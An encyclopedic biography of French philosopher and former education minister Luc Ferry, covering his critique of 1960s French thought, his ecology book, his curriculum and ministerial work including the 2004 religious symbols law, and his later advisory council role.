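# Luc Ferry: philosophy professor, education minister and essayist

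## Training, university posts and first books, 1974 to 1992

Luc Ferry (born 1951) is a French philosopher who taught political philosophy, served as education minister from 2002 to 2004, and has since earned his living from books, lectures and newspaper columns. He comes up in debates about AI because he has written since 2016 about transhumanism, the project of improving human beings through medicine and technology, and published a book on artificial intelligence in 2025. In the 1980s and early 1990s, he developed much of what he brings to these subjects, first in a dispute with the French philosophers of the 1960s and then in one with radical ecologists.

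Ferry studied at the University of Paris 1 and at Heidelberg in Germany. In 1975 he passed the agrégation in philosophy, a competitive state examination that in most subjects recruits secondary-school teachers. He took a doctorate in political science in 1981 and in 1982 passed the agrégation in that subject, which recruits university professors. That same year he started at the Institut d'études politiques in Lyon (Sciences Po Lyon), where he stayed until 1988 while also teaching and supervising graduate research at Paris 1. He taught at the University of Caen from 1989 to 1996, before moving to Paris 7.

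In 1974, before he held any of these posts, Ferry founded the Collège de philosophie, a reading group meant for people outside the profession as well as in it. In an interview that Charles (1998) published as *Luc Ferry ou le pari de la liberté*, he said the idea was to read hard texts together, including Kant, Hegel and Heidegger, in a way that let non-specialists join in and understand something. He had seen the opposite approach as a young man, when he went to hear the French followers of Martin Heidegger, who met in a church in the rue Saint-Jacques. Their leader, Jean Beaufret, sat in the middle waving a cigarette. Some of the disciples copied his gestures, and Ferry thought Beaufret was himself copying Heidegger. Ferry also thought their obscurity served a purpose, because a philosophy that promises to free a few people from the illusions of the many needs a language that the many cannot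 follow.

### *La pensée 68*

In 1985 Ferry and Alain Renaut, who directed the Collège with him, published *La pensée 68* ("68 thought"), subtitled "essay on contemporary anti-humanism". They thought that four French thinkers had taken over German ideas and exaggerated them. The central chapters take one thinker each, and their titles in the English translation, *French Philosophy of the Sixties*, reflect much of this criticism: "French Nietzscheanism" for the philosopher and historian Michel Foucault, "French Heideggerianism" for Jacques Derrida, the philosopher of deconstruction, "French Marxism" for the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and "French Freudianism" for the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan.

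Ferry and Renaut use the term "anti-humanism" for philosophies that treat the free, self-governing subject as an illusion, a "subject" being a person considered as the author of his or her own thoughts and acts. In *Proceso al sujeto*, a Spanish translation of their own summary of the case, they start with Marx, Nietzsche and Freud, who taught their readers to look behind what people say for a class interest, a drive or a repressed wish. They argue that the French thinkers of the 1960s turned this suspicion into a general rule that everything anybody says is a symptom of something the speaker does not know about. But the interpreter has an unconscious too, so each interpretation is another symptom that needs interpreting, and nobody ever arrives at a fact. The rule therefore eliminates both truth in the ordinary sense, a statement that matches how things are, and the person who was supposed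 to be making the statement.

The attack on humanism took two forms at the time. Marxists around the philosopher Louis Althusser dismissed humanism as bourgeois ideology because of its talk of "man", which they said hid class differences. The heirs of Nietzsche and Heidegger traced it to Descartes, whose thinking subject claims to know itself completely and to master nature. Ferry and Renaut regarded Marxism and Heidegger's philosophy as directly opposed in both politics and theory. They suspected that a shared dislike of humanism let French writers borrow from both without noticing the conflict.

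Ferry and Renaut ask how the language of human rights can keep its meaning for someone who has undertaken to think "against subjectivity". A declaration of rights assumes that people are responsible for what they think and do, which is why it makes sense to protect their opinions as *theirs*. Ferry and Renaut's main example is Foucault, who made "the death of man" famous in the 1960s and drafted a new declaration of the rights of man near the end of his life. The question was timely because French intellectuals in the early 1980s were using human rights to criticise totalitarian regimes, and this was hard to reconcile with a philosophy that had no room for the bearer of those rights. The case Ferry remembered was Poland's treatment of the Solidarity trade union.

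They also thought that the rule of suspicion ruins argument. If speech is a symptom, a listener need only ask who is making a statement and from what position, not whether it is true. In an English version of the same essay, Ferry and Renaut (1989) compare the result to a detective's interrogation. Their example is a 1968 lecture in which Althusser called philosophy teachers petty-bourgeois intellectuals whose function is to instil the ruling ideology. Under the rule, a philosopher who objects to this only confirms the diagnosis. Yet Althusser was a petty-bourgeois philosopher by the same test, so he was worth listening to only if his own rule did not apply to him.

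Ferry and Renaut accept that the unconscious exists, that some statements are ideology and that some acts result from mechanisms nobody controls, so they were not trying to bring back Descartes. They object to explaining everything this way, which gives a proclamation of freedom of opinion the same standing as a slip of the tongue. They wanted philosophers to work out when to treat an act with suspicion and when to read it as free. In their summary they pose that question without answering it, which is a real gap because the whole dispute depends on where the line is drawn. They come closest to an answer with an idea borrowed from Kant. Knee (1986), in a review of *La pensée 68*, explains that complete autonomy is an illusion as a description of human beings but can still serve as a "regulative principle", a goal that guides what people do even though nobody reaches it. The French thinkers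 had reasoned that because the goal was unreachable, it meant nothing.

The book's title also makes a historical claim, and this is what got Ferry and Renaut into trouble. It ties these philosophies to May 1968, when a student revolt and a huge general strike shook France. The protesters demanded autonomy for the individual against "the System", while the philosophers taught that the individual's autonomy was an illusion. Knee puts this puzzle at the centre of the book. Ferry and Renaut answer that a revolt against all common norms leaves individuals with nothing to govern themselves by, so "be yourself" replaces self-government. They argue that the philosophers supplied the theory for this change. Adapting a thesis from the sociologists Daniel Bell and Gilles Lipovetsky, they conclude that the long-run result was the private, consuming individualism of the 1980s, which the rebels of 1968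 had meant to fight.

Knee was one of the milder critics. He found the discussions of the four thinkers too short and the tone too close to a pamphlet, and he doubted that Bourdieu was a better example of French Marxism than Althusser, but he granted the book "undeniable brio". Others were angrier. Cornelius Castoriadis, a philosopher whose revolutionary journal *Socialisme ou Barbarie* had influenced some of the students, answered Ferry and Renaut in 1986. Chollet (2015), in *Claude Lefort et Cornelius Castoriadis*, quotes his verdict that "68 thought" was really anti-68 thought, and that it owed its mass success to the movement's failure. Castoriadis also objected to reading May as an outbreak of individualism, because he thought this confused individualism with autonomy, which he understood as something people exercise together. Ferry and Renaut replied to him in *68-86. Itinéraires de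 l'individu* (1987).

The historian Moyn (2008), in *From Revolution to Restoration*, thinks the early denunciations were deserved. Most of the texts under attack had existed before May 1968 without provoking anything, their authors had weak links to one another, and Foucault was in Tunisia. Rockhill, in *The Myth of 1968 Thought and the French Intelligentsia*, adds that Foucault had sat on a commission for the university reform that helped to set off the protests, and that Bourdieu was marking exams in cafés. Derrida marched with the students on 13 May but distrusted their enthusiasm. Lacan signed a letter in their support, but the following year he told a hostile student audience that, as revolutionaries, they wanted a master. Rockhill is a Marxist who sympathizes with neither side, so he has no motive to defend the four against Ferry and Renaut.

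The critics have the stronger case on the history. In the 1989 essay, *The Philosophies of '68*, Ferry and Renaut concede that readers misunderstood these philosophers and in some cases did not read them at all. They rest their case instead on assumptions that the philosophers shared with the cultural left of the time, which is a much weaker claim than their title suggests and harder to test. But their argument about rights does not depend on where anyone was in May 1968, and the objections from Castoriadis, Moyn and Rockhill leave it largely intact.

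The row surprised Ferry. He told Charles in 1998 that he and Renaut had thought they were opening a new debate, since the old one seemed finished in France, and that he saw how cutting the book was only when he reread it. *La pensée 68* had presented its targets as enemies of the Enlightenment, the eighteenth-century movement that set reason against inherited authority, but by 1998 he saw them as partly continuing it. In his account, the great philosophers from Descartes to Hegel had translated Christian ideas into the language of reason, and Nietzsche, Marx, Freud and Heidegger then criticized the religion that remained in their work. Ferry thought the French followers of these critics went too far, but that they too wanted to free people from illusions, and he admitted that the book had not given them credit for this. He said he had not changed his mind about the rest.

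### Freedom and secular humanism

Ferry wrote or edited several more books in these years, including *Heidegger et les Modernes* (1988) and *Pourquoi nous ne sommes pas nietzschéens* (1991), both with Renaut, and *Homo Aestheticus* (1990). Through them he developed a secular humanism as an alternative to the anti-humanism he had attacked. It holds that human freedom and bonds can ground values without God and without taking nature as a guide.

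Ferry takes his idea of freedom from Rousseau by way of Kant. Everyone begins life stuck in a family, a language, a social class, a nation and a body, and freedom, he told Charles, is the ability to tear oneself away from these. Rabaut Saint-Étienne, a revolutionary of 1789, had said that "our history is not our code", and Ferry adds that our nature is not our code either. Joseph de Maistre, an enemy of the Revolution, remarked that he had met Italians, Germans and Frenchmen but never man in general. Ferry reads the Declaration of the Rights of Man as protecting this human being in general, who deserves respect whatever community he or she belongs to or has left.

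Ferry accepts that circumstances influence people, but he borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's distinction between a situation and a determination. Being born poor, or a woman, or with certain genes is a situation, which often determines what a person does but need not. Ferry's best evidence for this margin of freedom is that when people argue or vote, they take the choice to be their own and do not suppose that their nation or family is choosing through them. This shows that people cannot help presupposing freedom in such moments, but not that they have it. Ferry seems to know this. His friend André Comte-Sponville, a philosopher, follows Spinoza in thinking that everything happens by necessity, and the two agreed that neither of their starting points can be refuted. Both are metaphysical bets, and Ferry gives someone who begins from necessity no strong reason to switch.

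Human bonds entered Ferry's thinking later. He told Charles that he had long believed secular moralities, whether Kantian or utilitarian, could replace religion, but that he no longer did. Even if everyone respected everyone else's freedom and interests, he argued, they would still not know what makes a life worth living. His answer was love, though he conceded that this left nearly everything still to be explained.

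### *Le Nouvel Ordre écologique*

In 1992 Ferry published a book about nature, *Le Nouvel Ordre écologique. L'arbre, l'animal et l'homme*, which won the Médicis prize for essays. The Portobello Bookshop's author note for *Why We Are Not Nietzscheans* also lists a Prix Jean-Jacques-Rousseau among his awards, without naming the book that won it.

In *The New Ecological Order* (the English title), Ferry distinguishes two kinds of environmentalism. Democratic ecology protects the surroundings of human societies through reform. Deep ecology, founded by the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, holds that nature has value in itself, apart from any use to people. Ferry accepts that human beings have duties regarding nature, but he objects to deep ecology, which he considers a threat to democracy when its followers take it to the extreme. His argument rests on his account of freedom. Human beings can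 depart from nature, and do so whenever they act against an instinct or care for someone whom natural selection would have eliminated. So the fact that something is natural cannot settle whether it is right. (He later used the same argument to defend transhumanism.) He thinks people who treat the natural order as a source of commands are returning to views of the world from before 1789, in which humans had an assigned place.

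The argument works well against anyone who says "this is natural, therefore good", but it is less decisive against deep ecology. A deep ecologist can accept that nature does not determine how humans should act, and that they are free to depart from it, and still hold that a forest has worth independent of humans. Ferry's idea of freedom does not rule this out.

The most disputed pages deal with Nazi Germany. Ferry discusses three laws passed between 1933 and 1935, on animal protection, hunting and the protection of nature. A hostile commentary on the animal-rights site End of Speciesism lists them. He concludes, among other things, that people can love animals and still hate human beings. He also compares the laws' treatment of animals as valuable in themselves with deep ecologists' claims about nature.

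Susan Power Bratton took up this comparison in 1999 in the journal *Ethics and the Environment*. Her main objection is that Ferry never documents how Nazi environmentalism was related to Nazi racism. She argues that German art and mass media had long split nature in two and depicted supposedly inferior people as unnatural, and that Nazi propaganda placed Jews outside nature and accused traditional Jews of cruelty to animals. She adds that Ferry idealises humanism and underreports the antisemitism in European thought, including that of the French Enlightenment, the tradition he prefers to claim as his own. These objections seriously weaken Ferry's comparison. The laws do show that a murderous regime could also protect animals, but if Bratton is right, the regime's hatred drew on ideas about who belonged to nature and did not come from valuing nature for its own sake. Ferry did not discuss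 the Nazi laws in his remarks on ecology to Charles, a year before her article.

Other readers complained that he made his opponents seem more alike than they were. A reviewer in the French journal Global Chance shared some of his doubts about Michel Serres, who had proposed a "natural contract", and Hans Jonas, who wanted fear to guide decisions about technology, but accused him of misreading both to group them with deep ecology. Flipo (2010), in *La "deep ecology", un intégrisme menaçant ou un libéralisme non-moderne*, went back to Naess's book and concluded that the dangers Ferry describes are real but that Naess does not hold the views in question. Cary Wolfe, writing from an animal rights perspective in the Electronic Book Review essay *Old Orders for New*, found Ferry too attached to liberal humanism to do justice to the difference and variety he says he values.

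In practical matters Ferry was more moderate than the book's reputation suggests. When Charles suggested that he had not welcomed Greens in government, he replied that he had never disputed the need for an environment ministry. He worried that polluting companies, newspapers that depend on catastrophe stories and Green activists all have an interest in something other than the truth, and that a television viewer who watches them argue about the ozone hole for 15 minutes learns nothing. He proposed a permanent committee of independent scientists and intellectuals, modelled on France's ethics committee for the life sciences, to tell the public which environmental fears are groundless, which are well founded and which scientists still dispute.

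## The curriculum council and the education ministry, 1994 to 2004

When Ferry proposed this committee in 1998, he had already been president of another committee of experts, the Conseil national des programmes (CNP), for about four years. The CNP advised the education minister on school curricula, from primary school to the last year of the lycée. Ferry played the job down, telling Charles that his public office was a "legend" and that the council was 21 scientists and humanities scholars doing administrative and slightly underground work. But Raulin (2006), the council's secretary general, describes a much more powerful body in *De nouveaux rapports entre science et politique*.

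### The curriculum council

Until the late 1980s, small groups around the ministry's general inspectors wrote the curricula, and few politicians took an interest. Lionel Jospin, a Socialist who became education minister in 1988, asked a commission to rethink what schools taught. One of its two chairs was Pierre Bourdieu, the sociologist whom Ferry and Renaut had criticized as their example of French Marxism. The commission suggested a permanent council, and a law of July 1989 set it up. Ferry's first national post was on this council.

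The founding decree provided for 22 members with five-year terms, renewable once. They came from schools, universities and the inspectorate, with a few from outside education. Ferry's presidency is usually dated 1994 to 2002, and the evidence fits. In *Le Conseil National des Programmes*, the mathematician Dacunha-Castelle, an earlier president, says the council's first period lasted four years, which puts the change in 1994. Raulin also names Ferry as president that year. François Bayrou, a centrist in a right-wing government, was education minister at the time. The left-wing government of 1997 to 2002 kept Ferry on, which supports his claim that the post was not a party one.

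About a dozen teachers, inspectors and academics drafted each new curriculum, and from 1994 the ministry also consulted the teachers who would have to use it on the drafts. The CNP then published its opinion. The Conseil supérieur de l'éducation, a larger body whose 97 members represented staff, parents, pupils, unions and local authorities, voted on the draft. The minister made the decision, and formally both bodies only advised.

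A negative opinion from the CNP sent a draft back to its writers for a long time, whereas a negative vote by the 97 rarely did. For several years only drafts that the CNP had approved reached the 97, and the minister applied them whatever the vote. Raulin calls this the position of a "prior censor" and thinks it did harm, because teachers resented a council that could get its way without giving reasons and ministers gave up a decision that belonged to them. Raulin's account is good evidence against Ferry's modest description because it criticises the institution from the inside.

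The council found it easier to stop things than to get what it wanted. In 1994, under Ferry, it issued guidelines for the collège, the four years of school after primary. It asked curriculum writers to rank content by importance, reduce it, make subjects consistent with one another and write clearly. Expert groups rewrote the collège curricula between 1995 and 1998, but Raulin admits that people quoted these principles more often than they used them to judge a draft.

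A procedural change in 1998 worked better. When the lycée curricula were due for rewriting, the council and the ministry began sending each expert group a joint letter stating the purpose of its subject. Before that, specialists had been free to decide that purpose themselves and then took offence when the council disagreed. In their 1999 letter to the physics and chemistry group, for example, the council and the ministry asked it to rebuild the first-year course to give a minimum of scientific culture to pupils who would go no further and a solid base to those who would continue.

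The council's opinions could be slow to take effect, as they were in technology teaching. In 1996 the council objected that a draft curriculum for pupils of about 12 to 14 looked like vocational training and named no precise knowledge for them to learn. The draft's writers wanted to model the subject on what companies do, while the council wanted pupils to make things. A compromise left this question open. In 2004, after Ferry had left, a new curriculum for the first year of the collège moved closer to the council's position.

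The council failed to reform the teaching of philosophy, the subject its president knew best. French pupils take philosophy in their last year at the lycée, and the council complained that the syllabus had grown vaguer over forty years. It wanted every pupil to learn some history of philosophy, and it wanted marks in the baccalauréat, the school-leaving examination, to depend less on luck. Ferry's old co-author Renaut chaired an expert group whose syllabus won the approval of both councils in May 2001, according to a document of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. By May 2002 the CNP was examining another draft, which came to nothing. In April 2003, when Ferry was minister, it concluded that changing the syllabus could no longer change how philosophy was taught. Many academics, inspectors and lycée teachers had opposed the council throughout, and although it could block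 a syllabus, it could not make the profession accept one.

The Haut Conseil de l'éducation later replaced the CNP. According to the Assemblée nationale, the council had nine members, chosen by the president of the Republic and other senior office-holders, and had to report each year on the results of the school system.

### The 2003 letter and its ten reforms

Ferry became minister for youth, national education and research on 7 May 2002, in the government that Jean-Pierre Raffarin formed after President Jacques Chirac's re-election. He had two junior ministers, Xavier Darcos for schools and Claudie Haigneré for research. Ferry was not a professional politician, and the public knew him mainly through his books. Some Americans found the appointment enviable. McLemee's *The Bull-Shit Detector* quotes the writer Paul Berman, who thought that a philosopher who joined an American administration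 "would get denounced instantly as a traitor to intellect".

A year later, the new minister set out ten reforms and asked for a public debate in *Lettre à tous ceux qui aiment l'école* ("Letter to all who love school") (Ferry, Darcos and Haigneré, 2003). Ferry meant the debate to lead to legislation the following year. The book was a best-seller, and the ministry also sent it free to 800,000 teachers (Tes, 2003, *Minister's book blames failures on liberal '60s*).

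Ferry blamed the troubles of schools on child-centred education and on the individualism at work since the 1960s, a diagnosis familiar from *La pensée 68*. Jospin's 1989 law, which had also created the CNP, had put the pupil "at the centre of the education system". Ferry and his junior ministers argued that this had not closed the gap between pupils who succeeded and those who did not, and that schools first had to restore the meaning and authority of knowledge.

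His figures support this argument less than he supposed. Nearly 15% of pupils entered the collège unable to read and write properly, and 158,000 young people had left education in the previous year without a diploma or qualification. But Ferry also records that the share of each age group with the baccalauréat rose from 19% in 1970 to 62.7% in 1995. A secondary school that keeps almost all its pupils will have more weak readers than one that sends them away early, whatever has happened in the wider culture. Ferry acknowledged the progress and dated the stagnation to the 1990s, which is rather late if the 1960s caused it.

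Reading came first among the ten reforms. Ferry wanted schools to prevent illiteracy from the *cours préparatoire*, the year when six-year-olds learn to read, instead of discovering it at 11. By his count, more than a third of pupils were in difficulty at the start of the collège, including those who could read but not fluently enough to follow lessons. He proposed alternating general and vocational lessons for older pupils who did not get on with the ordinary collège. He also promised more places for disabled children, whom secondary schools in particular often failed to admit. Teacher training would concentrate on subject knowledge and classroom management.

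Ferry did not accept that more money would solve these problems. He pointed out that the government had opened 30,000 posts for recruitment in 2003, but argued that results had been flat for ten years while the budget kept growing. He wanted schools to have more freedom to manage themselves and, in return, to commit to better results. He suggested that this autonomy might be the key to all the other reforms, but he ran into trouble over it because it came with decentralisation.

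### Strikes, universities and research

The government wanted to move about 100,000 non-teaching staff from the state's payroll to that of local authorities. Most were technical and maintenance workers, but the first plan also included school doctors, social workers and guidance counsellors. These staff feared for their status, and teachers feared that the state was withdrawing from education. Both groups went on strike in the spring of 2003, during a wider movement against the government's pension reform, and the protests lasted weeks. Many teachers were therefore already protesting against the government when they received Ferry's invitation to a debate.

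The government gave way on part of the plan. The doctors, social workers and counsellors stayed with the state, but a law on local powers transferred the technical and maintenance workers in August 2004, after Ferry had left office. The Assemblée nationale's verbatim record, the *Compte rendu intégral* (2004), shows that Raffarin had staked his government's survival on the bill in July, using a procedure that passes a bill without a vote unless the deputies bring the government down.

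Ferry presented his bill on university autonomy as a way for universities to develop their own strengths, and he paired it with French participation in a common European system of degrees. Students and university unions feared that it would make universities compete for money and students. Ferry postponed the bill in 2003, first during the spring strikes and again when students protested in the autumn. Universities gained financial autonomy through a 2007 law under a later minister, Valérie Pécresse.

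The researchers' revolt was awkward because Ferry and his colleagues had warned in the 2003 letter that too few young people were choosing science, and that France might not be able to replace the researchers who were about to retire. Early in 2004 researchers accused the government of making the problem worse by holding back research money and turning permanent posts into temporary ones. Haigneré was directly responsible for research, but she worked under Ferry. A petition spread quickly, and on 9 March hundreds of laboratory directors resigned from their administrative duties. The dispute was still going on when Ferry left, and the government that took office after the regional elections that month restored the permanent posts.

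### The law on religious symbols

Ferry did not originate the best-known measure of his term, the ban on conspicuous religious signs in state schools. French schools had faced disputes over pupils' Islamic headscarves since 1989, when the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, advised that wearing a religious sign did not by itself conflict with secular schooling. A school could act only if the sign amounted to pressure, provocation or propaganda, or disrupted school life. Head teachers had to judge each case, and the courts overturned some of their expulsions. In December 2003, after a commission under Bernard Stasi had studied the question, Chirac asked for a clear ban.

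Ferry presented the bill in January 2004. The main provision of the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi relatif à l'application du principe de laïcité* (2004) bars pupils in state schools from wearing signs or clothing by which they "conspicuously" show a religious affiliation. The government's explanatory statement gives the Islamic veil, the kippa and an obviously oversized cross as examples, and allows discreet signs. The ban also covers school trips and sports lessons. It does not apply to private schools, including those with state contracts. Teachers already had a duty of neutrality.

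Ferry made the debate harder for himself before it began. A communist deputy asked him in committee about a pupil with a beard, and he answered that the beard would fall under the law "as soon as it becomes a religious sign" (The Japan Times Weekly, 2004). Bertram (2004), in *A ban on beards*, found this ridiculous and noted, citing *Le Monde*, that Ferry had defended the policy with the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's principle that signs are arbitrary, meaning that only convention connects a word with its meaning. The principle is sensible when applied to clothes. Any object can become a religious badge if enough people treat it as one, so a fixed list of banned objects would soon be out of date. But this also means that somebody at the school has to interpret each pupil's appearance, which worried the bill's critics.

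According to the records of the Assemblée nationale, Raffarin opened the debate himself on 3 February. Ferry spoke the next day, before the Socialists' main speaker, and many Socialist deputies walked out. He gave three arguments from the situation in schools, beginning with the rise of hostile communities. He said that antisemitic acts in France had multiplied more than twentyfold between 2000 and 2002, and that other racist acts had risen by 205%. He argued that adults had a duty to stop children from forming religious or political camps in the classroom, ready to fight whenever a foreign conflict flared up, and said this was perhaps the law's only purpose. However, his figures were for the whole country and he gave none for schools, so they showed that there was a danger but not that headscarves or skullcaps contributed to it.

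Second, he told the deputies that he had met about a thousand head teachers and that all of them wanted a clearer rule. Under the 1989 opinion they sometimes had to side with a pupil against their own teachers, which could split the staff. Bayrou's 1994 circular against conspicuous signs could not hold up in court without a law behind it. Third, some girls who were believers but did not cover their hair were under pressure from others, who told them that good believers covered theirs.

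Ferry then traced French secularism to three changes during the Revolution: the law came from human will and reason instead of religion, people had dignity whatever community they belonged to, and no group could claim a law of its own. He called the second of these "abstract humanism" because it disregards a person's roots. Philippe Vuilque, a Socialist deputy, shouted that Ferry himself was abstract.

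Ferry had found this same idea of the human being in general in the Declaration of the Rights of Man, and here he used it to support a ban. The idea fits a girl who wants to resist her classmates or her family, but it is much less help with a 17-year-old who has thought about the matter and wants to wear a headscarf. Ferry held that upbringing is a situation and need not determine what a person does, so he could not simply assume that her community had decided for her. The argument about rival camps avoids this difficulty because it applies whatever her reasons are, but it means restricting her because of what other pupils might do.

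Patrick Braouezec, who sat with the Communists, attacked the law as a whole. He thought that its general wording disguised a measure against Muslim girls, that the law would be hard to apply in lycées where many pupils were legally adults, and that it would do nothing for the position of women. He quoted the sociologist Farhad Khosrokhavar, who expected tolerance to keep these girls away from fundamentalists better than a ban would. Alain Juppé, a former prime minister from Chirac's party, replied that women could still wear the veil everywhere else and that many Muslim women had asked the state to help them resist pressure to wear it. He accepted that a few lines of law would not cure the problem, but considered them a necessary signal and wanted a new anti-discrimination authority to go with them.

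Laurent Fabius, another former prime minister and a Socialist, supported a ban but objected to the word "conspicuously". The bill seemed to depend on what the pupil intended to show, but its explanatory statement relied on whether other people would immediately recognise the pupil's religion. A small cross or star can also reveal its wearer's religion at once, yet the government meant to allow those. The Socialists preferred to ban every "visible" sign. The government answered that the constitutional court or the European Court of Human Rights might strike down such a law, though Fabius complained that it had not shown why. Ferry argued that the 1789 Declaration protects religious expression that does not disturb public order, so the state could not forbid discreet signs. He hoped that religions would agree to move from conspicuous signs to discreet ones, and so from public display to private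 belief.

Fabius was right about the drafting. The next day another deputy, Patrick Roy, asked whether schools would need a ruler for crosses and whether he should shave off part of his own beard. He told the Assemblée nationale that the head teachers he had met were disappointed by the wording. This is a serious objection, because Ferry had justified the law by head teachers' wish for clarity. The explanatory statement did at least settle the most common case by naming the veil. The government also accepted an amendment requiring schools to talk to pupils before punishing them.

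The deputies passed the bill, which Ferry had prepared and defended, on 10 February by 494 votes to 36, and the Senate passed it on 3 March by 277 to 20. Chirac signed it on 15 March. Ferry left office 16 days later and the law took effect in September, although some accounts put him in charge of implementing it. He had promised the deputies a circular explaining to schools how to apply the law, and his successor issued it in May.

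### Leaving office

Chirac's party did very badly in the regional elections of March 2004, and Ferry lost his post in the reshuffle on 31 March. He was replaced by François Fillon, an experienced politician who had carried through the pension reform that teachers had struck against the year before. In a harsh verdict on Ferry, who had started out by asking everybody to talk, *Tough call for new minister* (Tes, 2004) described Fillon's job as restoring order and calming tempers throughout the education system, and completing the national debate on its future.

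Opponents in parliament thought Ferry was both wrong and long-winded. During his speech on the religious symbols bill, the Socialist Julien Dray called him a bore and demanded Darcos instead, although Ferry's own side applauded him at the end. In 2005 Ferry published his reflections on being a minister in *Comment peut-on être ministre ?* ("How can anyone be a minister?"), whose subtitle calls it an essay on whether democracies can be governed.

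## From minister to essayist, 2004 to 2026

Ferry was without a public post for just over three months. On 8 July 2004 Raffarin's government created the Conseil d'analyse de la société (CAS) to advise the prime minister on social questions, and Ferry became its *président délégué*, or delegate president. Official documents sometimes call him its president or vice-president. He still held the title in January 2012, when France's economic and social council (CESE) heard him as a witness, according to its *Questions à Luc Ferry* (2012).

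The Socialist deputy Jean-Pierre Balligand asked the prime minister in *Question écrite n° 50322* why France needed another such body when it already had a planning commission, an economic and social council and a council of economic analysts. The government answered in March 2005 that private life was changing fast, and that the public would accept decisions more readily if people from outside politics had debated them first. The new council resembled the committee of scientists and intellectuals that Ferry had proposed in 1998 for environmental questions. It had a budget of €150,000 for 2005 and no permanent staff, and its members were unpaid, although Ferry received an allowance.

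### The civic service report

The council's report on civic service shows what its advice could achieve. France had suspended compulsory military service in 1996, and by 2008 six people in ten said they missed it. After riots in the suburbs in the autumn of 2005, the weekly magazine *La Vie* appealed for a new civilian national service, and more than 400 members of parliament signed the appeal. In the 2007 election campaign, the Socialists, the Communists and Nicolas Sarkozy's party, the UMP, all favoured making it compulsory. Sarkozy won, and on 18 March 2008 he asked Ferry to study how a civic service could work, according to the records of the Assemblée nationale.

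*Pour un service civique* (Ferry, 2008) recommended starting civic service with volunteers. Ferry granted that there were serious arguments for compulsory service, which would mix young people from different backgrounds, as military service was supposed to have done, and remind them that they had duties as well as rights. But six months for everyone would involve 600,000 to 700,000 people a year and cost €3 billion to €5 billion. Conscription had also been justified by the need to defend the country, which a professional army now did. Ferry expected young people to ask why adults who were leaving each of them nearly €20,000 of public debt should demand six months of their time as well. No country had compulsory civilian service without military service, and in Germany, the usual example, it was an alternative to the army.

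Some politicians hoped to make the obligation lighter by splitting it into short periods. Ferry calculated that a person who gave half a day a week would need about 100 weeks, or nearly two years, to complete three months. With 600,000 people starting every year, the scheme would therefore need 1.2 million posts. He also thought charities would have little to offer such recruits beyond photocopying and fetching coffee.

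His preferred model was Italy, where about 50,000 young people were serving as volunteers and more than 100,000 had applied. An Italian state office accredited organisations seeking volunteers, then checked each proposed project. Every project had to take at least four people, so that volunteers would meet others unlike themselves. The organisations chose volunteers from the applicants and signed a contract with each of those chosen, who received about €450 a month. France's existing voluntary scheme had only around 2,700 people. Ferry suggested that a new one might start with 8,000 volunteers at a cost of about €60 million and grow until it took 10% to 20% of each age group.

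Ferry defended voluntary service on principle, rather than as a cheap substitute for compulsion. He argued that nobody can force another person to be generous and that people feel no real gratitude for help that someone had to give, so young people who wanted to be useful and earn respect could get neither from an obligation. This is a good reply to anyone who expects compulsory service to make people generous. But supporters of compulsion mainly wanted to teach duty and respect for authority, and Ferry admitted that a voluntary service did not address either. He also cited a satisfaction rate of 90% among the Italians, but they had all chosen to take part, so the figure is weak evidence of how conscripts would feel.

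As minister in 2003, Ferry had wanted schools to restore the authority of knowledge against the individualism of the 1960s. In the 2008 report he still blamed individualism for a decline in language and manners, but he thought that any attempt to bring back traditional authority would fail, and that a reform should begin with what individuals wanted for themselves. He left open whether the service might become compulsory later. Most supporters of compulsory service whom the council heard accepted a volunteer trial of perhaps five years before a referendum.

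Ferry gave Sarkozy the report on 10 September 2008. He expected more than 60,000 volunteers by 2014, about 9% of an age group. The UMP deputy Georges Colombier (2009) reminded the government of this forecast in *Question écrite n° 45610* that spring. The government replied in June that it was still examining the scheme's scope and funding. It also described Ferry's assignment as a report on a *voluntary* service, so Sarkozy may have favoured a voluntary scheme from the start.

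Parliament passed a law creating a voluntary civic service in March 2010, and an agency to run it followed in May. The foreword to Gualezzi's *Sur le service civique* (2015) traces the agency partly to Ferry's report and partly to a campaign by intellectuals of various political views. That division of credit seems fair, since the demand for a civic service was older than the report, but most politicians had wanted a compulsory one. The government was slower to apply the law. According to Centre Inffo (2011), by November 2011 it had still not issued the rules on allowances for volunteers abroad or given parliament a report on civic service leave for employees that was due by June 2010.

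### The end of the council

The council published its reports as books with Odile Jacob, a commercial publisher, in a series that Ferry edited. In June 2011 Lionel Tardy, a deputy from the government's own side, asked in *Question écrite n° 111461* why the public had to buy work it had already paid for. The government replied that the council wrote essays for general readers, not administrative reports, and so needed a publisher who could reach those readers. Odile Jacob contributed to the cost of the research, Ferry received nothing for editing the series, and each book could go online free after 18 months.

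That November, Jean-Pierre Brard went further in *Question écrite n° 123187*, complaining that the council revolved too much around Ferry and resembled a club more than a cross-section of society. He also noted that its website announced the opening of a school named after Ferry in Ricarville, Normandy. The government never answered, and the question lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in June 2012.

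A new Socialist government abolished the council by a decree of 22 April 2013. In its reply to *Question écrite n° 34772*, the government told Isabelle Le Callennec that an official review had found the council too mixed to keep as a separate body, but had not questioned the quality of its work. A new commission for strategy and forecasting took over its role. The government was cutting about 100 advisory bodies, and the same decree abolished a council on employment and incomes, so there is little reason to read the decision as a verdict on Ferry. Saving money is also unlikely to have been the motive, since the council cost €135,600 to run in 2012, when it met ten times.

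### The chair at Paris 7

While he led the council, Ferry was also a salaried professor at Paris Diderot (formerly Paris 7). French newspapers, including *Le Monde* on 7 June 2011 and *Libération* on 8 June, reported that he did not teach there. He had been on leave while he was a minister, and exempt from teaching at other times because of his official duties.

The 2007 law gave universities autonomy, which Ferry had wanted as minister, but it also made this arrangement harder to sustain. Before the law, the state paid professors directly, so a university that lent one to the government lost a teacher but no money. Afterwards, universities paid the salaries from their own budgets.

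In *Question écrite n° 112170*, the Socialist deputy David Habib (2011) set out the dispute three weeks after the first reports. According to Habib, Paris Diderot had ended Ferry's secondment to the council and asked him to teach the hours his post required. His exemption ran out on 30 September 2010. Ferry did not teach the following year, and the university asked him to repay his salary. Fillon, by then prime minister, announced that the state would reimburse the university. Habib asked why nobody had drawn up an agreement between Ferry and the university, and whether Ferry would get another exemption for the coming year. Habib received no answer, and Ferry gave up the chair in 2011.

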